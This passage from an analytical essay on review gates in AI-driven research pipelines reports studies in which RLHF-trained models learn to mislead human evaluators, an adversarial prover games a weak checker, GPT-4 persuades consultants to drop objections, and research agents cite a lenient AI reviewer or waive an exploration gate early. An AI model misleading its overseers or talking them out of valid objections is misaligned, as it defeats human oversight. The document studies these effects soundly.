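| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, evaluators' detection rate therefore fell from about 70 percent to 52 percent. On the reading task, their accuracy on wrong answers ended up below chance. It was not very high at the start either, which is unsurprising because they had three minutes to read a text of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

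Wen and colleagues calculated acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the possibility that people accepted a larger share of wrong answers because training had corrected the ones that were easiest to spot. Evaluators didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

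In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being right instead of seeming right. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, and that training need not make errors harder to see.

### The dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and argued that its set-up made misleading answers far more likely than ordinary training would. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the text that the question was about, so they could reward arguments for sounding plausible but could not check them. The model in training saw only the beginning of the text, which according to GPT-4o was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases, so it could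 do little better than guess and argue well for its guess.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the texts again, the model learned little, so access to the evidence accounts for much of the gain.

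Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the original models, but it is now doubtful whether typical training would produce such models or an effect that large. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they left the information out intentionally, since real raters often can't check a long text. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this, though they agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

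Together, the two experiments help assess the reply that aiming for approval also improves the work. The reward went up in both, and only a separate measure of accuracy showed that one model had learned to read the text and the other had not. The dispute also suggests that a critic in a pipeline should see the source data. A critic that sees the finished wage report but not the payroll data is in much the same position as the reward model without the text, and can judge only whether the choice of comparison states sounds reasonable.

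### Training for solutions that weaker checkers can follow

Rewarding correctness alone can also make outputs harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

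The researchers wanted *legible* solutions, which a reader can follow well enough to spot any error. They defined a system as checkable if the model gives correct solutions that the checker accepts (*completeness*) and the checker rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could produce (*soundness*). No checker of informal reasoning is fully sound, so they aimed for an approximation.

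The method alternates between training a small checker and training a larger model that plays two roles. In both roles, the larger model earns a reward for solutions that the checker accepts, but the solutions must be right in the helpful role and wrong in the adversarial role. The checker then learns from both kinds. In the main experiment, the checker had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power.

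Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people became better and faster at judging them. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the model's had been before training, and were right much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*, and note that it might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote the explanation.

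In a variant, the model's only reward was the checker's score, whether or not the solution was right. The score kept rising while the solutions got worse, and the researchers ended a round once accuracy fell below 20 percent. Accuracy took longer to fall that far in later rounds, after the checker had learned from earlier failures, and with some of the larger checkers it eventually stayed above the cutoff for a whole round. A check that designers keep updating with the errors it missed can therefore work for longer than a fixed one. But there was no good evidence that this variant made solutions easier for people to judge.

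All of this training relied on problems with known answers. Nobody can tell the checker which wage reports were wrong, so a team would have to hope that habits learned on mathematics carry over to wage reports. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test whether such habits carry over.

### When the reviewer questions the answer

A reviewer who resists automation bias and questions an AI's answer faces another difficulty, because the agent that replies also produced the work.

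Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers analysed all 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, the model usually defended its recommendation. It first added more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

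Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 appear to be the ones who tried to check the model's answers. Neither account reports how many changed their minds, or how many of those had been right to doubt. The study is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 responded to questions, but weak evidence of how often professionals give up a valid objection. Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation.

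The effect on a gate depends on which objections the agent's replies remove. Suppose the official at first objects at the same rates as the critic in the earlier example of 100 drafts, to 60 percent of faulty drafts and 20 percent of sound ones. Without any replies from the agent, 18 percent of the released drafts would be faulty. If the agent then talks the official out of half of all objections, valid or not, the figure rises to 25 percent. But if its replies settle three-quarters of the mistaken objections and none of the valid ones, the figure falls to 15 percent, and the official also releases more sound work. An experiment could distinguish these cases by planting errors in some reports and recording which objections the official still holds after the conversation.

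Until someone measures this, the official can look for the answer outside the conversation, as Walsh recommends. For example, payroll data will show whether restaurants in the neighbouring states were already growing faster, however well the agent argues. Walsh also recommends separate AI judges that criticise the output. The study did not test them, and a judge that runs on the same model may accept the agent's argument as readily as the agent did.

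## Experiments on whole pipelines with and without gates

A check that works well alone may add little to a pipeline whose other checks catch the same errors. Researchers can measure what gates add by running a whole pipeline with and without them and having experts judge the results. Zhu and colleagues did this for both of their economics pipelines. In two other studies, experts judged mathematics and AI research that AI reviewers had already screened.

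### The HLER experiment

HLER is a pipeline for studies that use data. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported 200 runs of it on four datasets, 100 with its safeguards and 100 without. In each run, AI agents proposed a research question, estimated an effect and drafted a paper. All runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reasoning agents that both versions shared had identical prompts.

The pipeline has two safeguards. The first is fixed code in R, a statistical programming language, which builds the dataset and calculates the estimates. The model only proposes questions, criticises methods and interprets results. The second is a researcher, who decides at three gates which question to study, whether the identification strategy is credible, and whether to publish. Without the safeguards, the model wrote its own code and each stage led automatically to the next.

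Zhu and colleagues had three economists or quantitative social scientists rate every run without knowing which version had produced it. Each rater passed or failed the run on three criteria, and the majority decided. A run was feasible if the dataset could support the analysis. Its identification was credible if the comparison could plausibly show cause and effect. Its output was consistent if the text matched the estimates and the references were real.

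| Share of runs | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Consistent output | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement between the raters was also reasonably good, averaging 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

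Invented references or facts were the main fault in 21 failed runs without safeguards and 3 with them. Mismatches between results and text fell from 18 to 3. Data-handling errors were the main fault in only one run of each version, even though the model wrote its own code in one version. Raters recorded only one main fault per failed run, so the counts may omit other data-handling errors they saw. Still, the counts give little evidence that fixed code helped mainly by preventing data-handling errors.

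The human gates may have contributed little to the rise in feasibility. In the March experiment on HLER's first version, Zhu and Wang compared questions that a model proposed after reading an audit of the dataset with questions it proposed from little more than the dataset's name. With the audit, 69 of 79 questions (87 percent) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41 percent) without it. Human gates played no part in this difference, and the figures are close to the 83 and 37 percent in June.

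Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the safeguards would help most on data unfamiliar to the model. The largest drop in failures, from 88 to 16 percent, was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, a dataset whose name returns only two results in the medical literature database PubMed. The other three datasets don't fit the prediction. China's retirement survey has the fewest PubMed results of the three, but its drop was the smallest, from 64 to 20 percent. Each version ran only 25 times on each dataset, so the differences between datasets are suggestive at most.

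### Containment and repair

Thirty-five of the 100 runs with safeguards failed on identification, but only 16 counted as critical failures. This is because Zhu and colleagues recorded a success, which they call *containment*, when the researcher refused to publish a study over a flaw. Containment keeps a faulty output from the user but doesn't repair it. At most 16 of the 35 runs were critical failures, so the researcher must have withheld at least 19.

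The paper doesn't report the total number of refusals, so the share of released papers that were faulty is uncertain. If the researcher withheld 19 papers, 16 of the 81 released were faulty, or 20 percent. If the researcher withheld 40, 16 of the 60 released were faulty, or 27 percent. Both figures are far lower than the 72 percent without safeguards but higher than the reported 16 percent.

The rule also makes refusal look better than it is, because a researcher who refused every paper and named a flaw each time would have a failure rate of zero. A fairer measure would also count the sound papers that the pipeline produced. Without safeguards, 28 runs in 100 had no critical failure. With them, at most 65 runs produced a sound paper, since the other 35 lacked credible identification. Some of those 65 could have failed on feasibility or consistency, but probably not many, because faults tended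 to occur together. Without safeguards, at least 59 of the 72 failed runs must have failed on all three criteria.

The safeguards both stopped bad papers and reduced how many flawed studies the pipeline produced, since the share of runs with weak identification fell from 69 to 35 percent. This drop of about half is smaller than the headline reduction of more than three-quarters.

One study that the researcher refused to publish shows how containment works. It compared rural and city residents to test whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. The fixed code showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which is also the fault in the minimum-wage report. Early drafts understated this problem and restricted the sample in an attempt to save the estimate. Later AI reviews treated the problem as a reason not to publish,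 and the researcher stopped the study at the last gate. The study must already have passed the identification gate, because the pipeline had gone on to write drafts, but the paper doesn't explain why it passed.

In another run, the pipeline changed its conclusion. The study examined whether joining an insurance scheme led older people to spend more on outpatient care, and the early drafts claimed that it did. But people tended to change schemes around retirement, and illness can cause retirement, so poor health could explain the extra spending. The final paper reported only an association and scaled back its policy claims.

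This removes a false claim without answering the original question. The official with the minimum-wage report would face the same choice. Withholding the report would prevent a bad recommendation, and narrowing it to "jobs fell 2 percent behind" would give the legislature a true statement. But only a better comparison group could show how the wage rise affected jobs.

### What the raters could see

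Only runs with safeguards could end in a refusal, so a rater who read a refusal would know that the run had safeguards. Zhu and colleagues write that the raters evaluated gate decisions as well as outputs. They don't report asking the raters to guess which version produced each run, a test that would have shown how well the blinding worked.

A rater who knew that a researcher had stopped a study might judge the rest of the run more leniently, or more strictly if they had learned of a flaw from the refusal. This bias has less room to affect feasibility, which more than doubled, because feasibility involves simple factual questions, such as whether the dataset contains a variable. It is harder to rule out for identification, which requires more judgement.

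The raters also had no criterion for judging whether a refusal was right. The study can't show how many sound papers the researcher withheld, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the gates. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how different researchers would decide the same cases either.

### Fixed code and human gates, separately

The main experiment removed the fixed code and the human gates together. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues made another 80 runs on two Chinese health surveys, with 20 for each combination of the two safeguards.

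| Critical failures | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| No fixed code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Runs with gates had fewer failures in both rows, but the groups are small. If gates made no difference, results as far apart as 4 and 7 failures would occur about 48 percent of the time, and results as far apart as 9 and 14 about 20 percent of the time. Adding the rows gives 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without, a gap that would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. By the usual standard of 5 percent, the experiment doesn't establish that human gates reduced failures.

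The evidence is stronger for fixed code than for human gates. There were 11 failures in 40 runs with fixed code and 23 in 40 without it, a difference that would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The paper's title, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, stresses the safeguard with the weaker support. The gates may still have a large effect. They reduced failures by an estimated 20 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about 40 points.

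Even a real reduction might not show that the researcher could recognise bad papers, since a refusal counts as a success here too. Failures fell by 38 percent, from 21 to 13. A researcher who withheld 38 percent of papers at random would, on average, produce the same reduction.

The 80-run experiment also doesn't show that people caused the whole effect. HLER has AI approval agents at its gates, and the version without safeguards removed both them and the researcher, without testing the two separately. Some or all of the improvement might have come from the AI agents, which would cost far less to keep than a researcher.

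Zhu and colleagues suggest that gates and fixed code work better together. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to 40. The extra 10 points correspond to two runs out of 20, and the paper rightly calls this finding exploratory.

### Five tasks in economic theory

Zhu and colleagues tested pAI-Econ-claude, the staged pipeline for theoretical models, by giving five research requests both to the pipeline and to the same underlying model in an ordinary workspace without gates. Two evaluators then scored each pair of finished manuscripts without knowing which was which. One was an AI model, and the other was a human economist who had not helped design or run the pipeline but knew the authors.

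Both evaluators preferred the gated manuscript in the same four of the five tasks. If the two versions were equally good, the gated one would win at least four tasks 19 percent of the time. With gates, the average severity of five kinds of failure, such as proof gaps and overstated interpretations, dropped from 1.58 to 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. Overall usefulness rose from 2.60 to 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5.

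The results look different when the two evaluators' scores are separated. In the table below, readiness means how close the manuscript is to standing alone as a piece of theory.

| Average score | AI evaluator, gated | AI evaluator, ungated | Economist, gated | Economist, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure severity (0 to 3, lower is better) | 1.20 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| Overall usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
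| Readiness (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The gain in usefulness comes entirely from the AI evaluator's ratings. The economist found the two sets of manuscripts equally useful on average, but saw fewer serious failures in the gated ones and considered them more ready. An AI evaluator may favour the tidy, well-structured text that a staged AI pipeline produces. Because only one economist read the manuscripts, the study can't show whether others would agree.

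The gated version did best on the request about nutrition labels, which contained the false premise that the American candy market is a monopoly. The ungated version built its theory on that premise, while the gated one switched to two competing firms. In the new model, firms adjust their prices when labels become simpler, and only a third of the shift towards healthier products remains. Average usefulness was 4.0 for the gated manuscript and 2.5 for the ungated one.

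Zhu and colleagues planted that premise to test a check the pipeline already had, so the result shows that the check can work, but not how often ordinary requests contain an error it would catch. Excluding this task lowers the average gain in usefulness from 0.50 to 0.25 points and the reduction in failure severity from 0.42 to 0.35.

The gated version did worse on the request about education and China's household registration system. The ungated manuscript covered school quality, family borrowing, barriers to migration and access to city jobs. The gated pipeline reduced these to a simpler model in which a child invests in education if their ability is above some threshold. The simplification might have been worthwhile if the mathematics had been right, but the gated manuscript contained the faulty threshold and welfare claim described earlier.

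The gate that checks for trivial results made the welfare error more serious, because it classified several other findings as supporting material and the welfare result as the main contribution. The paper's central claim was therefore wrong. The authors preferred this manuscript in their own blind reading, before they saw the evaluators' scores, partly because it was more polished.

In the remaining three tasks, the checks found errors that the pipeline could only partly repair. In a model of food prices, an early calculation favoured a food subsidy over a cash payment. A numerical check showed that the solution method was faulty, and the corrected calculation favoured cash in all eight cases tested. But the paper still couldn't prove that its model has only one long-run outcome. In a model of farming, a numerical search failed to find a solution for 378 combinations of values, so the researcher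 narrowed the claims to exclude the range containing them. Both repairs relied on computation that a pipeline without gates could also run.

Gated manuscripts gained most on internal consistency, which rose from 2.2 to 3.3, and on proof quality, which rose from 1.7 to 2.5. Even after the increase, proofs had the lowest usefulness score of any dimension. Scores for testable predictions fell from 3.5 to 3.2, perhaps because the ungated models kept more institutional detail.

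Besides its gates, the gated version had the advantages of a library of standard models, a fixed sequence of stages, optional numerical analysis and more help from an expert. It also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the computing allowance as the ungated model. With that much computing, the ungated model could have written several manuscripts, and a reader could have picked the best. Some pairs compared a full paper with a shorter theory section, so the evaluators may have rewarded completeness. The model also changed from task to task, so the results can't show which kinds of request benefit most.

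### What an AI verifier passed in mathematics

In another kind of study, experts read everything that an AI check lets through. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's mathematics agent Aletheia, which worked on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia contains an AI verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. The verifier passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians then judged them.

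| Stage or verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, already solved in the literature | 9 |
| Correct for the intended problem, seemingly new | 4 |

Of the 200 solutions with a clear verdict, 68.5 percent were flawed and 6.5 percent correctly solved the intended problem. The verifier still saved a lot of work, because the team could not have read solutions to all 700 problems. But a pipeline that released every solution the verifier passed would have published about ten flawed solutions for each correct solution to the intended problem.

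These numbers also imply that the verifier caught at most 78 percent of flawed solutions (488 / 625), since it passed 137 and can have rejected at most 488. The share is lower if it rejected any correct solutions. Nobody graded the rejected solutions, so the number of correct ones among them is unknown.

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first read the 212 solutions quickly and narrowed them to 27 candidates, accepting that some of their judgements would be wrong. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts about novelty.

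The team spent more effort finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended question than checking its logic. At one point the team counted nine seemingly new solutions, and later ruled some out because they were already published or answered a different question, never because of a mathematical error. A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught either problem. The human gate was most useful here because reviewers drew on knowledge of what Erdős had meant and what others had published.

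Human judgement also had limits. Five mathematicians graded one solution, which justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted it, but the fifth thought it was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published a proof from another run of the agent. If only one mathematician had reviewed the solution, the outcome would have depended on which one.

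The study had no group without human review, so it can't measure how much people improved the mathematics. It does show that they screened out far more flawed proofs than they repaired. The published solutions are Aletheia's proofs, rewritten with minor corrections, and the team did not try to fix the 137 flawed ones.

### Two papers that AI reviewers also rejected

AI reviewers can correctly reject a paper without helping the generator improve it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a tabular model was built for. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. A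 researcher from each original team then graded the resulting papers.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, conclusions that the experiments did not support, and writing that was hard to follow.

Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. For example, one agent tested six signals that might reveal a change in the data, found none that worked well, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no advantage. The AI reviewer, and later the human grader, objected that six failures don't establish this.

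The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also had to write a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing.

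Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A pipeline that releases work as soon as any reviewer approves would have released papers that the experts rejected.

One gate in the experiment was ineffective because an AI could waive it. In earlier trials, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours. An agent could start earlier if a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

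The experiment can't establish whether the agents' own AI reviewer is accurate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Testing it requires papers that experts would accept. The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. This may have affected their scores, although a neutral reader would probably have raised many of the same objections.

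### A trial that would isolate the human gate

None of these studies varies only the human decision. A trial could do so by running many requests, such as questions about minimum wages in different states, through the same generator, fixed code and AI critics. When a draft reaches the human gate, the pipeline would send out one copy unchanged and send another to an official who can release it, return it or refuse it. Both copies start from the same draft, so any difference between them would come from the gate.

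Raters would then read every draft as it stood before the gate, including those the official refused, with no comments or other traces of the official's decision. If the official returned a draft, the raters would also read the revised version, mixed in with the others. This would solve the blinding problem in the HLER experiment and show whether each refusal was justified.

The results need separate counts for containment and repair. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are faulty and the official's decisions turn out as follows.

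| Outcome at the gate | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged | 12 | 63 |
| Returned, repaired and released | 6 | 0 |
| Refused | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 70 |

Under HLER's coding rule, this pipeline has a failure rate of 12 percent. A reader's risk of getting a faulty report is 15 percent, because 12 of the 81 released reports are faulty. The legislature gets 69 sound reports, one fewer than it would without the gate, because the official refused seven sound drafts and repaired six faulty ones. The gate's benefit therefore comes almost entirely from keeping 18 faulty reports away from readers. Whether that is worth the official's time depends on how much harm a faulty report does.

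A third copy of each draft could go to an AI approval agent with the same power to release, return or refuse. Comparing the agent with the official would show what the person adds. A fourth copy could go through another round of AI revision that costs as much as the official's time. The trial should include several officials and record how long each spends, since a result from one careful reader may not apply to a busy office.

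Such a trial would also have to be larger than HLER's 80-run experiment. If each group has its own separate runs, the trial needs about 140 runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 35 to 20 percent. Groups of 20, as in HLER's experiment, have at most about a one-in-five chance. Giving each group copies of the same drafts reduces the number needed, because the groups then no longer differ in their drafts.

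Copying works best for a gate at the end of a pipeline. If the official reviews an early step, such as the choice of comparison states, the generator still has to estimate the effect and write the report after the copies separate. The copies can then differ by chance even if the official approves the draft unchanged. The trial would have to continue each copy several times and compare the averages, so the raters would have more reports to read.

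## What review costs and when it pays

A trial like that would show how many faulty reports an official stops, but not whether stopping them is worth the official's time. Spending an hour on each draft makes sense if a misleading report would waste months of the legislature's work, but not if someone could correct it with one email. Expressing both the review time and the harm from faulty reports in minutes makes them comparable.

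### One gate, in minutes

Suppose a review takes V minutes. An error that the reviewer catches takes R minutes to repair, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on. A false alarm wastes A minutes while someone establishes that the draft was sound. A gate then pays when

q × d × (c − R) > V + (1 − q) × f × A

The left side is the average saving per draft. A share q of drafts are faulty, the gate catches a share d of those, and each catch reduces the loss from c to R. The right side is the review time plus the time lost to false alarms on sound drafts.

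The table uses the critic from the earlier example, with a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. In the table, an escape takes up ten hours (c = 600 minutes), a repair 10 minutes, a review 15 minutes and a false alarm 20 minutes.

| Faulty drafts | Minutes saved by catching errors | Minutes spent on review and false alarms | Net gain per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 106 | 18 | 88 |
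| 10% | 35 | 19 | 17 |
| 2% | 7 | 19 | −12 |

The gate breaks even when 5.3 percent of drafts are faulty, so a better generator can make a useful gate a waste of time even if the reviewer is as good as before. A second gate can be wasteful for the same reason. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty, 5.3 percent of those that pass the first gate still are, so an identical second gate would only break even. This assumes that the two gates err independently. If they tend to miss the same faults, the second would lose time.

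An AI critic's false alarms still take up people's time, even though its reviews take almost none. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89 percent of developers check whether AI comments on the code they are reviewing are valid. If V is zero in the example and 2 percent of drafts are faulty, the gate saves 3 minutes per draft when a false alarm takes 20 minutes to dismiss, but loses 5 minutes per draft when it takes an hour.

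The official spends time on review, while the legislature bears the consequences of errors that review misses. An office that counts only its own time would conclude that no human gate is worthwhile.

The cost of an escaped error, c, is the hardest number to supply. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests reporting the value of c at which the decision changes, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. In the example with 10 percent faulty drafts, the gate is worthwhile if an escaped error costs more than 320 minutes. The official can judge whether a misleading report would cost more than that without knowing the exact cost.

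### How long a review should last

The inequality takes the length of the review as given. Lijo, an independent researcher, asks how long it should be, using a formula that Koopman published in 1946 in work on search for the US Navy. If a draft contains an error and finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute. After V minutes, one more saves q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes on average. Setting this equal to 1 gives

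best V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, it is 5/590, or 0.85 percent.

| Faulty drafts before review | Best review time | Share of faulty drafts caught | Faulty drafts that escape, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
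| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that, in this model, a better generator saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of escapes until the error rate falls below q†. The reviewer stops once the chance that an undetected error remains is too small to justify more searching. That stopping point depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they cause, not on how many there were at the start, so a better generator only lets the reviewer reach it sooner. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves κ ln 10 minutes, or 11.5 in this example.

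An office that wants fewer escapes can make errors easier to find, for example by showing a plot of earlier restaurant growth next to the agent's choice of states. If κ is 2.5 minutes instead of 5, q† falls to 0.42 percent. With 10 percent of drafts faulty, the total time spent on review, repairs and escapes also falls, from 18 to 11 minutes per draft.

The time needed varies with the type of error. The official may find a wrong percentage in minutes but need two hours to discover that the neighbouring states are a poor comparison. With κ = 120 and the other values unchanged, q† is 20 percent, so looking for that fault is worthwhile only if more than one report in five has it. If a misleading report wastes 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold drops to 2 percent.

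The reviewer in the one-gate example is slower than the one in the table. Catching 60 percent of errors in 15 minutes implies that κ is about 16 minutes and q† is 2.8 percent. Only 2 percent of drafts are faulty, which is below q†, so a shorter review would not have made that gate worthwhile, even without false alarms.

### The cost of over-trust

Reviewers decide how long to check a draft from their estimate of the error rate, which may be too low, for example after many drafts without an error. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1 percent are. The reviewer will then think 0.8 minutes of review is best, when the best length is 12.3 minutes. The shorter review saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time no longer spent on repairs. But the share of all drafts that are faulty and pass review rises from 0.85 to 8.5 percent, which adds 46 minutes per draft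 later on. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

In general, a reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, provided the true rate is high enough that the reviewer still checks a little. Overestimating the error rate is much cheaper. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes, because the extra checking also catches some errors. A reviewer who doesn't know the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

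A reviewer who trusts the AI too much spends 12 minutes less on each draft, so over-trust would look like an improvement if only review time were measured. The loss is visible only when missed errors are counted too.

### How many clean drafts justify skipping review

By this reasoning, an office can stop reviewing once the error rate is below q†. But it first has to estimate that rate by auditing drafts in full. If the true rate were exactly q†, the chance that k audited drafts were all sound would be (1 − q†)ᵏ. That chance falls to 5 percent when k is about 3/q†. With a threshold of 0.85 percent, the office would have to audit 352 drafts without finding an error.

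Even a generator good enough to go unchecked will usually fail this test. One that makes an error in 0.5 percent of drafts has only a 17 percent chance of producing 352 sound drafts in a row. If the office allows one error in the sample, it needs about 560 drafts. If the auditors recognise only 80 percent of faulty drafts, the office needs about 440 drafts without a detected error instead of 352.

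An office that produces 50 wage reports a year would need seven years to collect 352, and it would probably replace the generator several times before then. The evidence covers only one generator on one kind of task. Higher stakes make the requirement stricter, since a larger c lowers q†. Skipping review is therefore realistic for routine, high-volume work, but seldom for an unusual report on which a law depends.

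### Where the search model fails

Lijo's formulas assume that a draft contains at most one material error, that every repair works, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. They also assume that the reviewer decides in advance how long to read. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the escape rate is no longer constant. It falls from 0.84 percent when 2 percent of drafts are faulty to 0.60 percent when 30 percent are, so slightly more errors escape when the generator is better.

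The logarithmic rule also depends on the exponential detection curve. Lijo tried two other curves, and the rule failed for both. The result about over-trust holds for any curve. A reviewer who believes the error rate is lower spends no more time checking and lets through at least as many errors.

The least realistic assumption for work like the wage report is that enough time will uncover any error. Some errors lie in a blind spot, where more reading doesn't help. If a share ρ of errors is invisible to the reviewer and the search model holds for the rest, the best review lets through

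ρq + q†

of all drafts, as long as checking still pays. With ρ = 10 percent, 3.9 percent of drafts escape when 30 percent are faulty, and 1.9 percent escape when 10 percent are. A better generator then does reduce escapes, because it makes fewer errors that the reviewer can't see. This assumes that ρ stays the same, and it could rise if the errors that remain are the subtle ones.

### AI reviewers with the wrong error rate

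Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted one-page briefs with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some drafts contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

According to the reviewer's instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each fault that review missed lost ten hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, and it saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were faulty (27/600).

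When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32 percent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Extra lookups found fewer errors on average than the first, which fits the model's assumption. When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make and knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, everything in about half at 5 percent, and everything in all reviews at 10 percent or higher.

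Lijo tested over-trust on 40 draft briefs, 12 of which (30 percent) contained an error. The reviewer caught every error when it was told the true rate. When its instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

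Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5 percent of briefs still went out with errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the stated 3 percent error rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. The false error rate made the reviewer check less often but did not worsen its judgment when it checked.

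Skipping the check was the right decision for a reviewer relying on the 3 percent figure, because a full check was worthwhile only above 4.5 percent. The experiment therefore shows how a wrong number in a pipeline's instructions can mislead a reviewer, not that AI reviewers generally trust too easily. It was also small, used one reviewer model and planted errors, and can't show how people would behave. Instructions that give critics a figure for the generator's reliability should at least use one measured on the same kind of work.

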